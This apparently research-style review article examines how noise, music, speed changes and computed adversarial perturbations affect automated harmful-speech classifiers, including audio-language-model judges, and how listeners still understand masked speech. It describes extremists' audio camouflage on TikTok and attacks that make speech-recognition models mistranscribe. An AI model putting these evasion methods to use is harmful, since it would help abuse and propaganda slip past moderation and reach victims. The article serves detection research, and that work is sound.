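# Background noise, music and other inserted sounds in harmful audio: effects on automated detection and on human listeners

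## How automated systems detect harmful speech

Harmful audio is sound that breaks the law or the rules of the platform that carries it, such as abuse in a game's voice chat, sexual remarks to a child, a fraudulent phone call or a recruiting speech for an extremist group. Game effects, traffic, music or other voices often accompany such speech, either by accident or because someone added them. Any sound that competes with speech is called a masker. A masker can change an automated detector's output even when listeners can still follow the words. Few studies have directly tested moderation systems on speech with added sound, and most of the evidence comes from speech recognition, hearing science and related detection tasks.

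### What platforms look for

Each platform writes its own list of harmful content. Roblox, an online gaming platform, lists eight categories in the model card for its current voice classifier: requests for personal information, discrimination, harassment, sexual content, illegal or regulated content, dating and romantic talk, profanity, and "disruptive audio". Other services add impersonation by cloned voices and harmful sounds without words. Both appear in the list that Kang, Fang and Li's *AudioGuard* (2026) draws from the policies of more than 20 audio platforms. According to *Hearing the Problem* (2025), a teaching case from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, live voice chat is one of the main channels for extremist ideology in games, and most publishers held back from policing it because of players' privacy and the technical difficulty.

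These harms differ in how much they depend on single words. A slur is recognisable in almost any sentence, while a scam call can consist entirely of polite sentences. Much of what voice moderation catches is the easier kind, which depends on particular words. Gamewave's *Roblox utilise une IA pour modérer le chat vocal* reports from a 2025 conference talk that about 85% of the toxic behaviour found on Roblox falls into four categories, with some fifty recurring keywords.

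### One clip, from waveform to decision

For example, a twelve-second clip might contain one player threatening another while the game's battle music plays. The microphone turns air pressure into a sequence of numbers called a waveform. At 16,000 numbers per second, the rate Roblox's classifier requires, the clip contains 192,000 numbers. Each is the sum of the speech and music at that instant, and the file doesn't record how much came from each.

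The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) states how strong the speech is relative to the masker, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log10(speech power / masker power)

Power here means the average of the squared waveform values. At 0 dB the speech and the masker have equal power, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. At 5 dB the speech has about 3.2 times (10^0.5) the power of the masker, and at 20 dB it has 100 times (10^2) the power. At negative values the masker has more power than the speech.

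Many systems begin with voice activity detection, in which a small program marks the stretches of audio that contain speech and discards the rest. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) reports that this step made its system more robust for users with noisy microphones and reduced the workload of later stages by about 10%. Any speech the program discards by mistake never reaches those stages.

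Automatic speech recognition (ASR) then turns the remaining speech into text. Engineers measure its quality by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word in a twenty-word threat gives a rate of 5%, even if that word is the violent verb and the transcript therefore no longer contains the threat.

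Transcription errors can make harmful speech harder to detect even when no other sound masks it. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) replaced one turn at a time in 100 harmless spoken dialogues with unsafe synthetic speech, making 24,000 variants that covered eight kinds of harm, from hate to deception, at five levels of severity. A text-only language model, LLaMA, then rated the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1. With perfect transcripts, the unsafe turn lowered the average score by 0.457 at the severity level where it made least difference. With transcripts from Whisper, a widely used ASR model, the corresponding drop was 0.282 for the large version and 0.288 for the small one. Their word error rates on the unsafe turns were only 1.95% and 5.27%. The large version made fewer than half as many errors, but its transcripts did not make the harm easier to detect. Ivry and Watanabe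 suggest that a handful of words carry the evidence of harm, so small errors can erase it. Average word error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a transcript is good enough for moderation.

The system then checks the text against a word list, runs it through a trained text classifier, or does both. Roblox's text filter combines a compact language model with hand-written search patterns. A classifier usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. In *ToxicTone*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this method to build a collection of Mandarin speech. They transcribed about 770,000 short clips and ran a text classifier on the transcripts. About 52,000 clips scored above 0.75 and went to human annotators for labelling. A system that transcribes speech with ASR and then judges the text is a transcript-based detector.

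Companies respond differently to a high score. Wizards of the Coast's *SpellTable Voice Moderation* describes a pilot for SpellTable, a service for playing the card game *Magic* over video, in which software flags speech and human moderators make every final decision. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat* explains that the system Activision introduced in *Call of Duty* in 2023 similarly reports the type of behaviour and its severity, and the company decides on enforcement. Roblox automates more of the process by having another model choose the consequence, starting with a warning to the speaker. Human review of flagged speech mostly corrects false accusations. It does little to catch harmful clips that scored too low, because moderators don't receive them unless another user complains.

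### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A miss is harmful audio that the detector labels harmless, and a false alarm is harmless audio that it labels harmful. Recall is the share of harmful clips that the detector flags, so every miss lowers it. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are harmful, so every false alarm lowers it. Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms but increases misses.

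Roblox set the threshold so that its detector flags 1% of harmless phrases, and its model card reports recall of 67.9% and precision of 68.5% for English. These figures imply that about 3.1% of the phrases in the English test contained abuse, or about 310 in every 10,000. The detector caught about 211 of those 310 and missed 99, and it wrongly flagged about 97 of the 9,690 harmless phrases.

If abuse were ten times rarer, the same detector would have the same recall but much lower precision. It would catch 21 of 31 abusive phrases but still flag about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Roblox similarly warned that its 2024 classifier, which performed very well on speech that users had already reported, was more likely to raise false alarms across all voice chat, where violations are rarer. The company therefore began with conservative thresholds. This choice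 matters for audio with a masker because, when the threshold is high, a smaller drop in a clip's score can cause the classifier to miss it.

### Classifiers that work on the sound itself

Transcribing every conversation on a large platform is slow and expensive. A direct audio classifier computes its scores from the waveform, without a transcript. Roblox had moved to this design by 2024. It kept the ASR and text filter pipeline only to label training data, and trained a smaller model to predict those labels from sound alone. That model works on windows of up to 15 seconds, long enough to hold 75% of the utterances in the company's voice chat.

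Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, a paper from Roblox, went a step further and used the transcripts themselves during training. Their classifier turns a clip into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. A separate text model turns the transcript of the same clip into another vector. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

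L = α × L(classifier) + (1 − α) × L(text)

The first term penalises wrong labels. In the version that worked best, the second term rewards the classifier for placing each clip's vector close to the vector of its own transcript and far from those of other clips. The best results came with α at 0.1, which gives the second term nine-tenths of the weight. After training, the classifier runs on audio alone, without the text model.

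Liu and colleagues report average precision, which summarizes precision across all possible thresholds in one figure. The added text raised it from 66.3% to 77.3% for racist speech. It reached 95.4% for profanity, but only 40.8% for bullying and 37.9% for dating and sexting. Part of this gap arises because average precision rises with the share of positive examples, and profanity filled about 64% of the English test audio while sexting filled about 12%. This cannot explain the whole gap, because racist speech was about as rare as sexting and scored twice as high. Liu and colleagues give a better explanation, which is that keywords are often enough to identify profanity and racism, while bullying and sexting depend on what a sentence means.

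A direct classifier trained in this way still gets its labels from transcripts. If the ASR software garbled a threat during labelling, the clip could enter the training data labelled as harmless. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) states that labels from transcripts cannot capture all the nuances of voice chat, and describes a further round of training on clips that people had labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall on English voice chat rose from 30.9% for the first open version to 59.1% for the second.

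The third version dates from June 2026. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 250,000 hours of machine-labelled and 29,000 hours of human-labelled speech. It has 320 million parameters, compared with 94.6 million in the first version, and covers 30 languages. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, its recall is 61% when languages are weighted by their share of Roblox's voice chat, and ranges from 29.5% for Czech to 75.2% for Polish. Even a current, well-resourced classifier therefore misses nearly four in ten violations in ordinary, unedited voice chat. Roblox does not break these figures down by background noise, and it left the "disruptive audio" category out of the evaluation.

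### Audio-language models as judges

A large audio-language model is a chatbot-style model that accepts sound as well as text. To use one as a safety judge, an operator writes the policy into the prompt, supplies a clip and asks for a score. No special training is necessary. The drawbacks are cost and instability. In Ivry and Watanabe's tests, changing only the prompt shifted a judge's sensitivity by as much as 0.4 on their scale, nearly as much as the full drop that perfect transcripts produced in LLaMA's scores.

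Adding audio to the transcript had mixed effects on detection. With both, the judges put the severity levels of hateful speech in the right order in about 71% of comparisons, against 54% with the transcript alone. For some models, though, the audio made no difference or made detection worse. The scores also vary too much within the paper to be a sound basis for ranking the models. Qwen2-Audio, given both audio and transcript, scored 0.231 for sensitivity in the main evaluation but −0.114 in a shorter comparison of six judges. A negative score means that at some severity level the model rated unsafe dialogues as safer than the harmless originals.

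Software can instead identify audio that a platform already has on file by computing an audio fingerprint, a compact code derived from a recording, and looking for a match among stored codes.

### What a transcript leaves out

Transcripts discard tone of voice, which can itself be harmful. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToxiAlert-Bench, a dataset of 32,561 English clips (about 61 hours) built to measure this. Each toxic clip is labelled by the source of its toxicity. ("Toxic" is the usual word in this research for abusive or otherwise harmful speech.) Only the words are harmful in 6,953 clips, both words and delivery are harmful in 2,551, and only the delivery is harmful in 6,728, so even a perfect transcript of any clip in this last group would seem harmless.

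Only the sarcasm, horror and sexual content categories contain clips whose harm lies in the tone alone. Most of these clips are probably synthetic, because Ba and colleagues had a language model write 6,408 sentences with harmless wording and a speech generator perform them in a sarcastic, frightening or sexual tone. A platform may well want to catch innocent words spoken in a sexual tone, but sarcasm and horror are not among Roblox's eight categories. ToxiAlert-Bench shows that speech can be harmful without harmful words and that text cannot reveal this harm, but it does not estimate how common such speech is in real conversations.

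Existing detectors did badly on the collection as a whole. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 50.1% of the time, because half of the test clips are safe. Yidun, a commercial moderation service from the Chinese company NetEase, was right 50.5% of the time. Two general audio-language models of the period, GPT-4o Audio and Gemini-2.5-Flash, reached 64.5% and 75.4%. Ba and colleagues' own classifier reached 86.3%, but it had the advantage of training on clips from the same collection. Yidun's result may be due as much to a mismatch between its rules and the benchmark's labels as to any failure to detect tone, though it also caught only 0.2% of the toxic clips in an older benchmark labelled by words alone.

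ToxicTone allows a closer comparison between text and sound because Luo and colleagues trained several detectors on the same clips. The final collection has 52,062 clips of 2 to 10 seconds, and human annotators judged 16,727 of them toxic.

| Detector | Input | Trained on ToxicTone | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX, a word list | transcript | no | 58.9% | 44.3% |
| COLDetector, a text classifier | transcript | no | 45.0% | 40.2% |
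| MuTox, a speech classifier | audio | no | 45.8% | 21.7% |
| Classifier on text features | transcript | yes | 56.0% | 59.1% |
| Classifier on speech features | audio | yes | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Combination of text, speech and emotion features | both | yes | 64.9% | 63.5% |

Suitable training data made more difference than the choice between text and sound. Among the detectors trained on ToxicTone, those using sound scored only about three points higher on each measure than those using text, and those combining the two had the highest precision. The comparison probably understates what sound can add, because Luo and colleagues had selected nearly all the clips with a text classifier, which would seldom have picked out a clip with polite words and a vicious tone.

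Emotional features alone are a weak substitute for words in detecting toxic speech. A detector that used only these features caught 41% of the toxic clips in ToxicTone. In an earlier Microsoft study, *Toxic Speech and Speech Emotions*, Lin and Emmanouilidou combined an emotion recogniser with a direct audio classifier and found that the combined model gave the emotional features far less weight than the moderation features. They suggest this is because speech in online moderation data is mostly negative in mood whether or not it breaks a rule, and because the emotion recogniser had learned from recordings made under more controlled conditions than the online audio.

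## What counts as a heuristic edit, and where such edits occur

Transcript-based detectors and direct audio classifiers both start from the waveform, so a change to the waveform can alter what either of them reports. People arrive at such changes in very different ways. A researcher with a copy of the model can calculate one, while someone posting a video may put a song under a speech because other accounts do the same. The rule-of-thumb kind is a heuristic edit, which is a change to the sound of a recording that meets three conditions:

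- The person chooses the change without access to the detector.
- Listeners can hear it.
- Listeners still understand what the speaker means.

Access to the detector means seeing its internal numbers, or sending it clip after clip and using the results to calculate the next change. Someone who has only heard that music helps does not have access. The boundary is blurred, because users learn a little about the detector whenever the platform removes one of their posts. The condition about hearing is weak, since a listener who takes the added sound for ordinary background still hears it.

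### Changes computed against a model

An adversarial perturbation is a change computed by optimisation to make a particular model err. The best-known early example in speech is *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), in which Carlini and Wagner attacked a speech-to-text network called DeepSpeech. According to *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, their method used the model's loss, which measures how far its output is from the output the attacker wants. A program used the loss to find a helpful change to the waveform, made that change, and repeated the process until the model produced the chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner could target any phrase, whereas earlier targeted attacks had only worked for phrases that sounded similar to the original. They could also target silence, which removed the speech from the transcript.

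This method is a white-box attack, meaning that it needs access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. The survey's example is a framework by Khare and colleagues that uses genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate changes and build new ones from the most successful. Neither method produces a heuristic edit, because both use the model's responses to determine the change.

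A listener who hears a faint hiss on a recording can't tell from that alone whether it is a heuristic edit, added on a hunch, or one computed against a model, because computed edits can be audible too. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, noted that people could easily identify the perturbations in earlier targeted attacks. Their own attack used auditory masking, in which one sound hides another from the ear, and a study with human listeners confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible. But more recently, *TransferBreaker* (2026) analysed about four hours of computed examples in Polish and found that the perturbation resembled a steady background hiss, faintly audible in the pauses between words. The speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard automatic measure of intelligibility.

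Edits differ in how people choose them and in what they need them to achieve. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates indistinguishable perturbations, which a person must not be able to detect, from content-preserving ones, which may be obvious as long as the content survives. Its example of the second kind is a pirated stream of a boxing match. The pirate has to get past software that compares the stream with the original, but viewers want to see the fight and will accept a cropped picture or a re-filmed television screen.

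Heuristic edits are content-preserving in this sense, and how much distortion a person can add depends on the listener. Like the boxing audience, people who seek out an extremist leader's speech will probably tolerate music over it. The target of a threat hasn't chosen to listen, but will understand it despite the distortion. A fraudulent caller has less freedom, because a strange noise on the line could make the victim suspicious.

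Gilmer and colleagues also argue that the defender gains a large advantage when the attacker has to move first. If a method of altering inputs doesn't depend on the defender's model, its results follow a stable pattern, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. Perturbations computed from the model lack this stable pattern because the attacker can calculate new ones after each retraining. Heuristic edits should therefore be easier to learn from, at least until people change how they make them.

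Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, so a threat with a song laid over it to get past a filter would qualify. Much of the literature they criticise uses the term only for restricted, often small, changes to an input that the model had handled correctly.

### Accidental noise and changed words

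Background noise that a microphone happens to pick up isn't a heuristic edit, because nobody added it on purpose. Benchmarks usually separate such noise from deliberate manipulation. *AudioTrust* (2025), which tests audio-language models, has separate categories for adversarial robustness, background conversation, environmental sound and noise interference. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), which tests automatic speech recognition, separates environmental noise from adversarial attacks and puts white noise in a separate category with digital effects such as chorus and tremolo.

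These categories describe a sound's supposed origin, which may not be identifiable from the waveform. Even the environmental noise in *Speech Robust Bench* is inserted, since the researchers mixed it into clean speech to control it. Traffic noise from an open window and from a sound library can produce very similar mixtures. Results on accidental noise are therefore useful evidence about deliberate noise, although they can't show which sounds people would choose to insert.

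*Speech Robust Bench* also includes adversarial attacks that apply to many utterances instead of one. Someone could in principle add such a ready-made perturbation without access to the model. The perturbation would still be adversarial, because its maker computed it against a model.

Speakers can also replace a prohibited word with one that sounds like it. They need no access to the detector, and listeners can hear the difference but still get the meaning if they recognise the substitution. Because the spoken wording itself changes, an accurate transcript can still look harmless, and better speech recognition would not help. Noise, by contrast, may cause ASR to transcribe words that nobody said.

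Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the term "heuristic" differently in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*. They list fourteen types of change that people might make to harmful audio. Five are basic changes to the signal, seven are compounds of these, and two concern pronunciation and fluency. They class noise as a basic type called "injection", which also includes repeated segments of the recording. They apply "heuristic" only to the last two types, which cover sound-alike words, altered accents, and pauses or repetitions that imitate a stutter. Their requirements for a valid edit, that the meaning stay the same and the change resemble something real users do, are close to the definition above.

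From here on, "heuristic" has its wider sense, which depends more on how a person chose the change than on which layer of the signal it affects. Added noise and music count, as do changes of pace or accent, but swapped words are still treated separately.

| Change | Who or what determines it | Audible | Meaning intact | Same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic edit | a person's rule of thumb | yes | yes | yes |
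| Adversarial perturbation | calculation against a model | sometimes | usually | yes |
| Accidental noise | circumstances | usually | often | yes |
| Sound-alike word | a speaker's rule of thumb | yes | for listeners who recognise it | no |

### Hard cases

A beep that replaces a slur is audible and can be added without a detector, but it may not preserve the meaning. Strictly, it fails that condition because the slur is no longer in the recording, though listeners can often work it out from the rest of the sentence. Broadcasters cover words so that audiences won't hear them. An article in The Conversation traces the practice to 1921, when a Newark radio station expected the actress Olga Petrova to say something about contraception and its engineers played phonograph music over her words. The article also cites research showing that bleeps draw attention to swearing and make it seem more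 frequent.

Although bleeps are a censorship tool, Wikipedia's article *Bleep censor* reports that since 2019 people have increasingly used them on words about contentious topics to evade algorithmic moderation, especially on TikTok and Meta's platforms. A bleep counts as a heuristic edit only if listeners can infer the missing word from context. Otherwise it is ordinary censorship. The same clip may therefore be a heuristic edit for a regular viewer and ordinary censorship for a new one.

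Music that completely drowns out the speech fails the condition on meaning too. Music that covers only some of the words is harder to judge, because intelligibility, the share of words that listeners repeat correctly, falls gradually and no particular value marks the loss of meaning. As with transcription errors, it matters which words are lost, and a listener who hears only half of a threat may still have no doubt that it is one. For moderation, asking whether listeners still recognise the harm makes more sense than requiring a fixed share of correct words.

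A sung threat fits the definition poorly for two reasons. Singing is a way of delivering words, so there may be no earlier, unsung recording for anyone to have edited. Singing also makes words somewhat harder to understand, even without accompaniment. Collister and Huron (2008), in *Comparison of Word Intelligibility in Spoken and Sung Phrases*, had three trained vocalists speak and sing 120 words at the end of a fixed phrase, using classical melodies for the sung versions. Twenty music students wrote down what they heard, and got 3.6% of the spoken words wrong and 26.3% of the sung ones. At those rates, listeners would miss about five words of a twenty-word threat when it was sung and less than one when it was spoken. They would probably miss fewer in a real threat, because it supplies context, whereas the fixed phrase gave no clue to the missing word. Most of the meaning would still be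 understood. Sung threats matter in practice because much extremist audio consists of chants.

The definition is harder to apply to harmful sounds without words, such as panting, which Wang and colleagues give as an example of pornographic audio. Intelligibility doesn't apply because listeners have no words to repeat. The condition on meaning can still hold in a looser form if listeners recognise the panting under added music. If someone instead adds panting to a harmless conversation, the panting is the harmful content, and there is no harmful speech for it to cover.

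The last case is a quarrel recorded in a noisy room. The insults are usually clear despite the noise, and the noise isn't an edit because nobody chose it. If one of the speakers had turned up the radio beforehand for the sake of the recording, the radio would count as an edit, even though the recording might sound identical.

### Altered recordings on TikTok

Most field research on these practices concerns extremist audio on TikTok. In *The TikTok Caliphate*, Karo, Divon and Hallinan (2026) studied how supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS) and al-Qaeda present their material there. Between January and July 2024, Karo searched the platform in English and Arabic, used its recommendations to find more, and bookmarked over 300 videos that explicitly supported jihadist groups. One of the five techniques the team identified in these videos is "audio camouflage". The others involve pop-culture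 references, blurred images, coded emojis and harmless openings that give way to propaganda.

In audio camouflage, supporters either change the sound of well-known nasheeds or publish the recordings under unrelated titles. Nasheeds are Islamic chants sung without instruments, and most have nothing to do with militancy. Changing a chant's speed or pitch fits the definition of a heuristic edit well, since the change is easy to hear and the message remains. A false title is not an edit because it leaves the sound untouched.

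Neither practice adds sound to speech. The closest example in the study is a single video in which a religious soundtrack plays over a speech by a former ISIS spokesman. Karo and colleagues interpret the soundtrack as a way to mask the speech, but they discuss the video under blurred images because the spokesman's face is also blurred. They don't report how a detector responded to the video.

The study also cannot establish that audio camouflage works. Karo and colleagues say they cannot judge how common or successful any of the techniques is. When they checked their bookmarks in October 2025, only 25 videos remained, fewer than one in twelve. They think TikTok's moderation removed some of the others after a delay, while users may have deleted some themselves. The edits did not keep most of these videos online permanently. They might have delayed removal, but nobody knows how long unedited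 versions would have lasted.

Researchers also have to infer, in part, why people make these edits. Slowed-down songs with added echo are popular on TikTok, and people make them for the mood and sometimes to avoid copyright detection. Karo and colleagues recognise that altered nasheeds fit this trend too. A supporter who slows down a nasheed may be hiding it from software, following the trend, or doing both.

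### Speeches combined with music

Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, looked at speeches instead of chants. TikTok users can take the audio of someone else's video, called an "original sound", and attach it to a new one. In *The 'original sounds' of terrorist leaders*, Ayad (2024) searched for the names of ISIS and al-Qaeda ideologues over three days in June 2024 and found 55 videos with more than 1.1 million views. Another 230 videos reused their audio. By 3 July, TikTok had removed 12 of the 55, but every video that reused a sound from those 12 was still online.

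The most reused sound, which was the soundtrack of 89 other videos, was part of a speech followed by an ISIS nasheed. Ayad found that speeches combined with nasheeds tended to spread further than speeches alone. Music may make a speech more attractive to reuse, so this finding does not show that the music helped the speeches evade detection. In the most reused sound, the nasheed came after the speech and so covered none of the words.

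A second ISD investigation, *NazTok* (Doctor, Fiennes and O'Connor, 2024), is firmer about motive. It examined 200 pro-Nazi TikTok accounts. One of its examples is a video with 105,000 views that sets an AI-generated translation of a Hitler speech to a pop song. The report describes music and reused sounds, which serve as coded references among extremists, as tactics for evading TikTok's moderation. This argument rests on the coded meaning of the sounds, not on music making speech harder to recognise. Much of the music has no hateful words, so moderators miss the reference that followers recognise.

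The investigation gives reasons for caution about that motive. Doctor and colleagues often found Nazi content more easily by searching for the relevant music than by searching for keywords, so the songs also helped people find the videos. The network's Telegram channels offered sounds for download as part of an open campaign for more views. The team also reported 50 accounts that promoted Nazism or posted hate speech alongside Nazi symbols. TikTok found no violations, and all 50 were still active the next day. It had banned 15 of them after two weeks and 23 after a month. Because accounts this open could stay up after a direct report, the fact that a video with music stayed up is weak evidence that the music protected it.

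Daria Alexe explains the same kind of video differently in an article for GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, about AI-generated English versions of Hitler's speeches. She says their visual style leaves out swastikas and other obvious symbols to avoid automated moderation. She treats the music as part of their "emotional design", which is meant to provoke strong reactions and attract younger viewers. Neither Alexe nor ISD reports a test that could separate these motives, such as comparing how often otherwise identical videos are removed with and without music.

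Counting these recordings doesn't settle the question either. Media Matters (2024), a media watchdog, found that many of the English-language Hitler clips had slow instrumental beats in the background, and that users had added another clip to at least 273 videos. But a Forward article republished by the St. Louis Jewish Light noted that some videos used the speeches to mock Hitler.

### Reuse without extremist intent

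In Ayad's study, about 28% of the people who reused the ideologues' audio showed no other sign of support for ISIS or al-Qaeda. One put a speech over a montage of baby photos, and another put one over a video of children at a playground. Misleading titles may have hidden the source from them, and the clips often lacked their original context. These users chose the sound but probably did not know there was anything to conceal.

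El Ghifari describes a similar process in *Jihadi Nasheed on Indonesian TikTok*, which analyzes how two militant chants circulate there. Users had made one of them, by a singer linked to al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula, the background music for cartoon figures, video-game clips and jokes about being brave enough to face ghosts. El Ghifari sees no clear ideological purpose in these joke videos, though he worries that repetition makes militant symbols feel ordinary. The other chant appeared mostly with solemn montages of conflict, and some users openly presented it as a song for warriors.

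Huether (2026), in *Sonic Contagion and the Typologies of Hate on TikTok*, goes further and argues that harmful audio can spread regardless of what its users believe. Her examples, from online fieldwork between 2020 and 2025, include cases in which the sound conceals nothing. In one, someone replaced the music at an Orthodox Jewish wedding with the chorus of a song that praises Hitler. In another, an AI-generated video set to Strauss's "Radetzky March" humiliates Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Huether interprets this pairing as antisemitic, although the march has no words and is innocent on its own. An audio detector could find the plainly hateful words in the wedding video, but the offence in the Zelensky video arises only from the combination of sound and picture.

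The wider collection by Wang and colleagues draws on YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok and includes clips with added noise. Its annotators likewise inferred intent, judging from the clips whether someone had altered them to get past moderation.

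## Why listeners still understand speech under noise and music

A threat with music over it can still frighten its target if the target understands it, and people usually understand speech even when the competing sound has as much power as the voice. At a crowded party, the voice someone wants to follow and the surrounding talk have roughly equal power, an SNR of about 0 dB. According to *The cocktail-party problem revisited* (Bronkhorst, 2015), a review of research on how people follow one voice among several, listeners at that level should understand sentences easily and isolated words somewhat less well.

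### Spare information in speech

Speech contains more clues than a listener needs to identify the words. A speaker's mouth starts moving towards the next sound before finishing the current one, so a consonant leaves traces in the vowels around it. Grammar and the subject of the conversation also limit which words can come next. Because of this redundancy, as researchers call it, listeners can still understand speech when part of its frequency range is missing, its loudest peaks are clipped or its changes over time are blurred.

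In 1950, Miller and Licklider tested redundancy over time by interrupting speech with silence. Listeners understood it relatively well over a range of interruption rates, even when half of the signal was missing. The rate determines how much each gap removes. When speech and silence take equal time, ten interruptions a second create gaps of 50 milliseconds, which usually remove only a fragment of a word, so listeners still hear part of nearly every word. At 1.5 interruptions a second, each gap lasts 333 milliseconds, long enough to remove a short word completely.

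Decades later, Bronkhorst and colleagues used the pattern of fully and partly correct answers to estimate how often listeners recover speech hidden by noise. The chance of recovering a missing phoneme (a single speech sound) was about 50% in real words and 20% in nonsense words. The chance of recovering a missing word was 70–90% in short everyday sentences, depending on their length, and about 50% in meaningless sentences with a familiar grammatical structure, so grammar helps even without meaning. If noise hides two words of a short, plainly worded threat, a listener will on average miss fewer than one of them.

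### Glimpses of the voice

Maskers rarely cover speech evenly. At any moment, a voice concentrates its energy in a few frequency regions, which shift as the speaker moves from sound to sound. To see which parts of the speech a masker leaves uncovered, researchers divide a recording into a grid, with frequency bands as rows and short slices of time as columns. In most cells, either the speech or the masker is clearly stronger. The ear responds roughly to the logarithm of a sound's intensity, so the weaker sound makes little difference in those cells. For example, a masker with a tenth of the speech's power raises the level in a cell by only 0.4 dB.

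A glimpse is a cell, or a group of neighbouring cells, in which the speech is strong enough compared with the masker. In *A glimpsing model of speech perception in noise* (2006), Cooke tested whether glimpses alone contain enough information to identify speech. Cooke adapted an ASR system to work from incomplete input, gave it consonants in twelve kinds of masker and compared its answers with those of human listeners. The glimpses were sufficient to identify the consonants, and the proportion of the grid they filled predicted intelligibility well. However, the model lost more of the cues to voicing, which separates "b" from "p", than human listeners did.

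Researchers state the criterion for "strong enough" as a local SNR, meaning the SNR within one cell. Cooke's models came close to the listeners' scores with the criterion set either around 8 dB or between −5 and −2 dB. The lower setting accepts cells in which the speech is slightly weaker than the masker. In *Distinct neural encoding of glimpsed and masked speech in multitalker situations*, Raghavan, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) recorded activity in the auditory cortex of seven epilepsy patients as they listened to two voices at once. A criterion of −4 dB best predicted that activity, which supports a value in the lower range.

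The following grid illustrates this with invented numbers. It divides 300 milliseconds of speech into six slices of 50 milliseconds, and each cell gives the speech level in decibels. The steady masker is at 50 dB in every cell. The masker with gaps has twice the power, 53 dB, in slices 1, 3 and 5, and is silent in the others. Both maskers therefore have the same average power, and the overall SNR is about 0 dB with either one. With a criterion of −3 dB, a cell survives if the speech has at least half the masker's power. S marks the cells that survive the steady masker, and G marks those that survive the masker with gaps.

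| Frequency band | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 | Slice 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 35 G | 52 S G | 54 S G | 33 | 30 G |
| Upper middle | 40 | 44 G | 41 | 38 G | 52 S G | 46 G |
| Lower middle | 45 | 56 S G | 48 S | 36 G | 55 S G | 49 S G |
| Low | 48 S | 57 S G | 46 | 35 G | 54 S G | 44 G |

Ten of the 24 cells, the peaks of the speech, survive the steady masker. Sixteen survive the masker with gaps. It hides two of the original ten, in slices 1 and 3, where it is louder than the steady masker, but it reveals eight others, including faint sounds.

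The Speech Intelligibility Index, a standard measure that Bronkhorst describes, makes a similar calculation for whole recordings:

index = sum over all frequency bands of [importance × (SNR + 15) / 30]

The SNR in each band is limited to between −15 and +15 dB, and the importance weights add up to 1. An SNR of 0 dB in every band gives an index of 0.5. The original formula uses long-term averages, so it gives the same result for a steady masker and for one with gaps. Rhebergen and Versfeld corrected this by calculating the index in frames of about 9 to 35 milliseconds and averaging the results. Suppose speech at a constant level is played with a masker that is on half the time, and the SNR is −3 dB while the masker is on. The index is 0.4 in those frames and 1 in the silent ones, which gives an average of 0.7. This slightly overstates the benefit of the gaps, because the ear takes a moment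 to recover after a loud sound. A later version of the calculation allows for that. Researchers need a separate conversion for each type of speech material to turn the index into a percentage of words understood.

Glimpses only partly explain which sentences listeners understand. *Explaining intelligibility in speech-modulated maskers using acoustic glimpse analysis* (2018) measured the proportion of the speech that listeners could glimpse and how often glimpses occurred. Together, the two measures accounted for about half of the variation in intelligibility between individual sentences.

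### Telling the voice from the masker

Listeners also have to work out which glimpses belong to the voice. Bregman named this field auditory scene analysis in a 1990 book, which drew mostly on experiments with tones and other simple sounds. Later work extended it to speech. Listeners rely on several cues:

- **Pitch.** A voice with a pitch of 120 Hz has components at 120, 240, 360 Hz and so on, while a musical note at 210 Hz has them at 210, 420 and 630 Hz. Components that fit one series tend to sound like one source.
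- **Onset.** Sounds that start and change together usually come from the same source. In an experiment that *Temporal coherence effects on voice attribution in multi-speaker stream segregation* (2025) describes, listeners could detect a difference of only 2–4 milliseconds in the timing of two tones.
- **Continuity.** The pitch of a voice usually changes smoothly, which helps listeners connect one glimpse to the next.
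- **Location.** Sounds from different directions reach the two ears at different times and levels.

*Evidence for temporal-coherence-based segregation of complex auditory scenes* (2026), a study of newborns' brains, suggests that the timing cue works very early in life.

Location is a powerful cue for separating sounds in a room, but it often disappears in an edited recording. If someone mixes a song and a speech into a single channel, both come from the same place. The remaining cues can still be enough to follow the speech. In Raghavan and colleagues' experiment, patients heard a man and a woman read different stories at equal power with no difference in location. When the researchers paused the recording and asked for the last sentence of the chosen story, the patients scored 90% on average, and none scored below 80%. The patients had heard each voice alone beforehand and knew which one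 to follow, so an unprepared listener might do worse.

In *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, Cherry (1953) recorded two different passages on the same tape in the same voice, so that listeners could not use a difference in voice to separate them. A listener had to repeat one passage aloud and could replay the tape as often as necessary. The listener separated the passages almost completely, but found the task very difficult and played some phrases 10 to 20 times. The errors were at most two or three words long, and most were plausible phrases. Cherry then made two speeches by stringing together 150 clichés from newspaper reports. This time the listener could not separate the speeches, and picked out whole clichés from both in roughly equal numbers. The words in a cliché help a listener predict the rest of it, but not which cliché comes next. The failure suggests that the listener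 had used the meaning of the original passages to tell them apart.

### How context fills gaps

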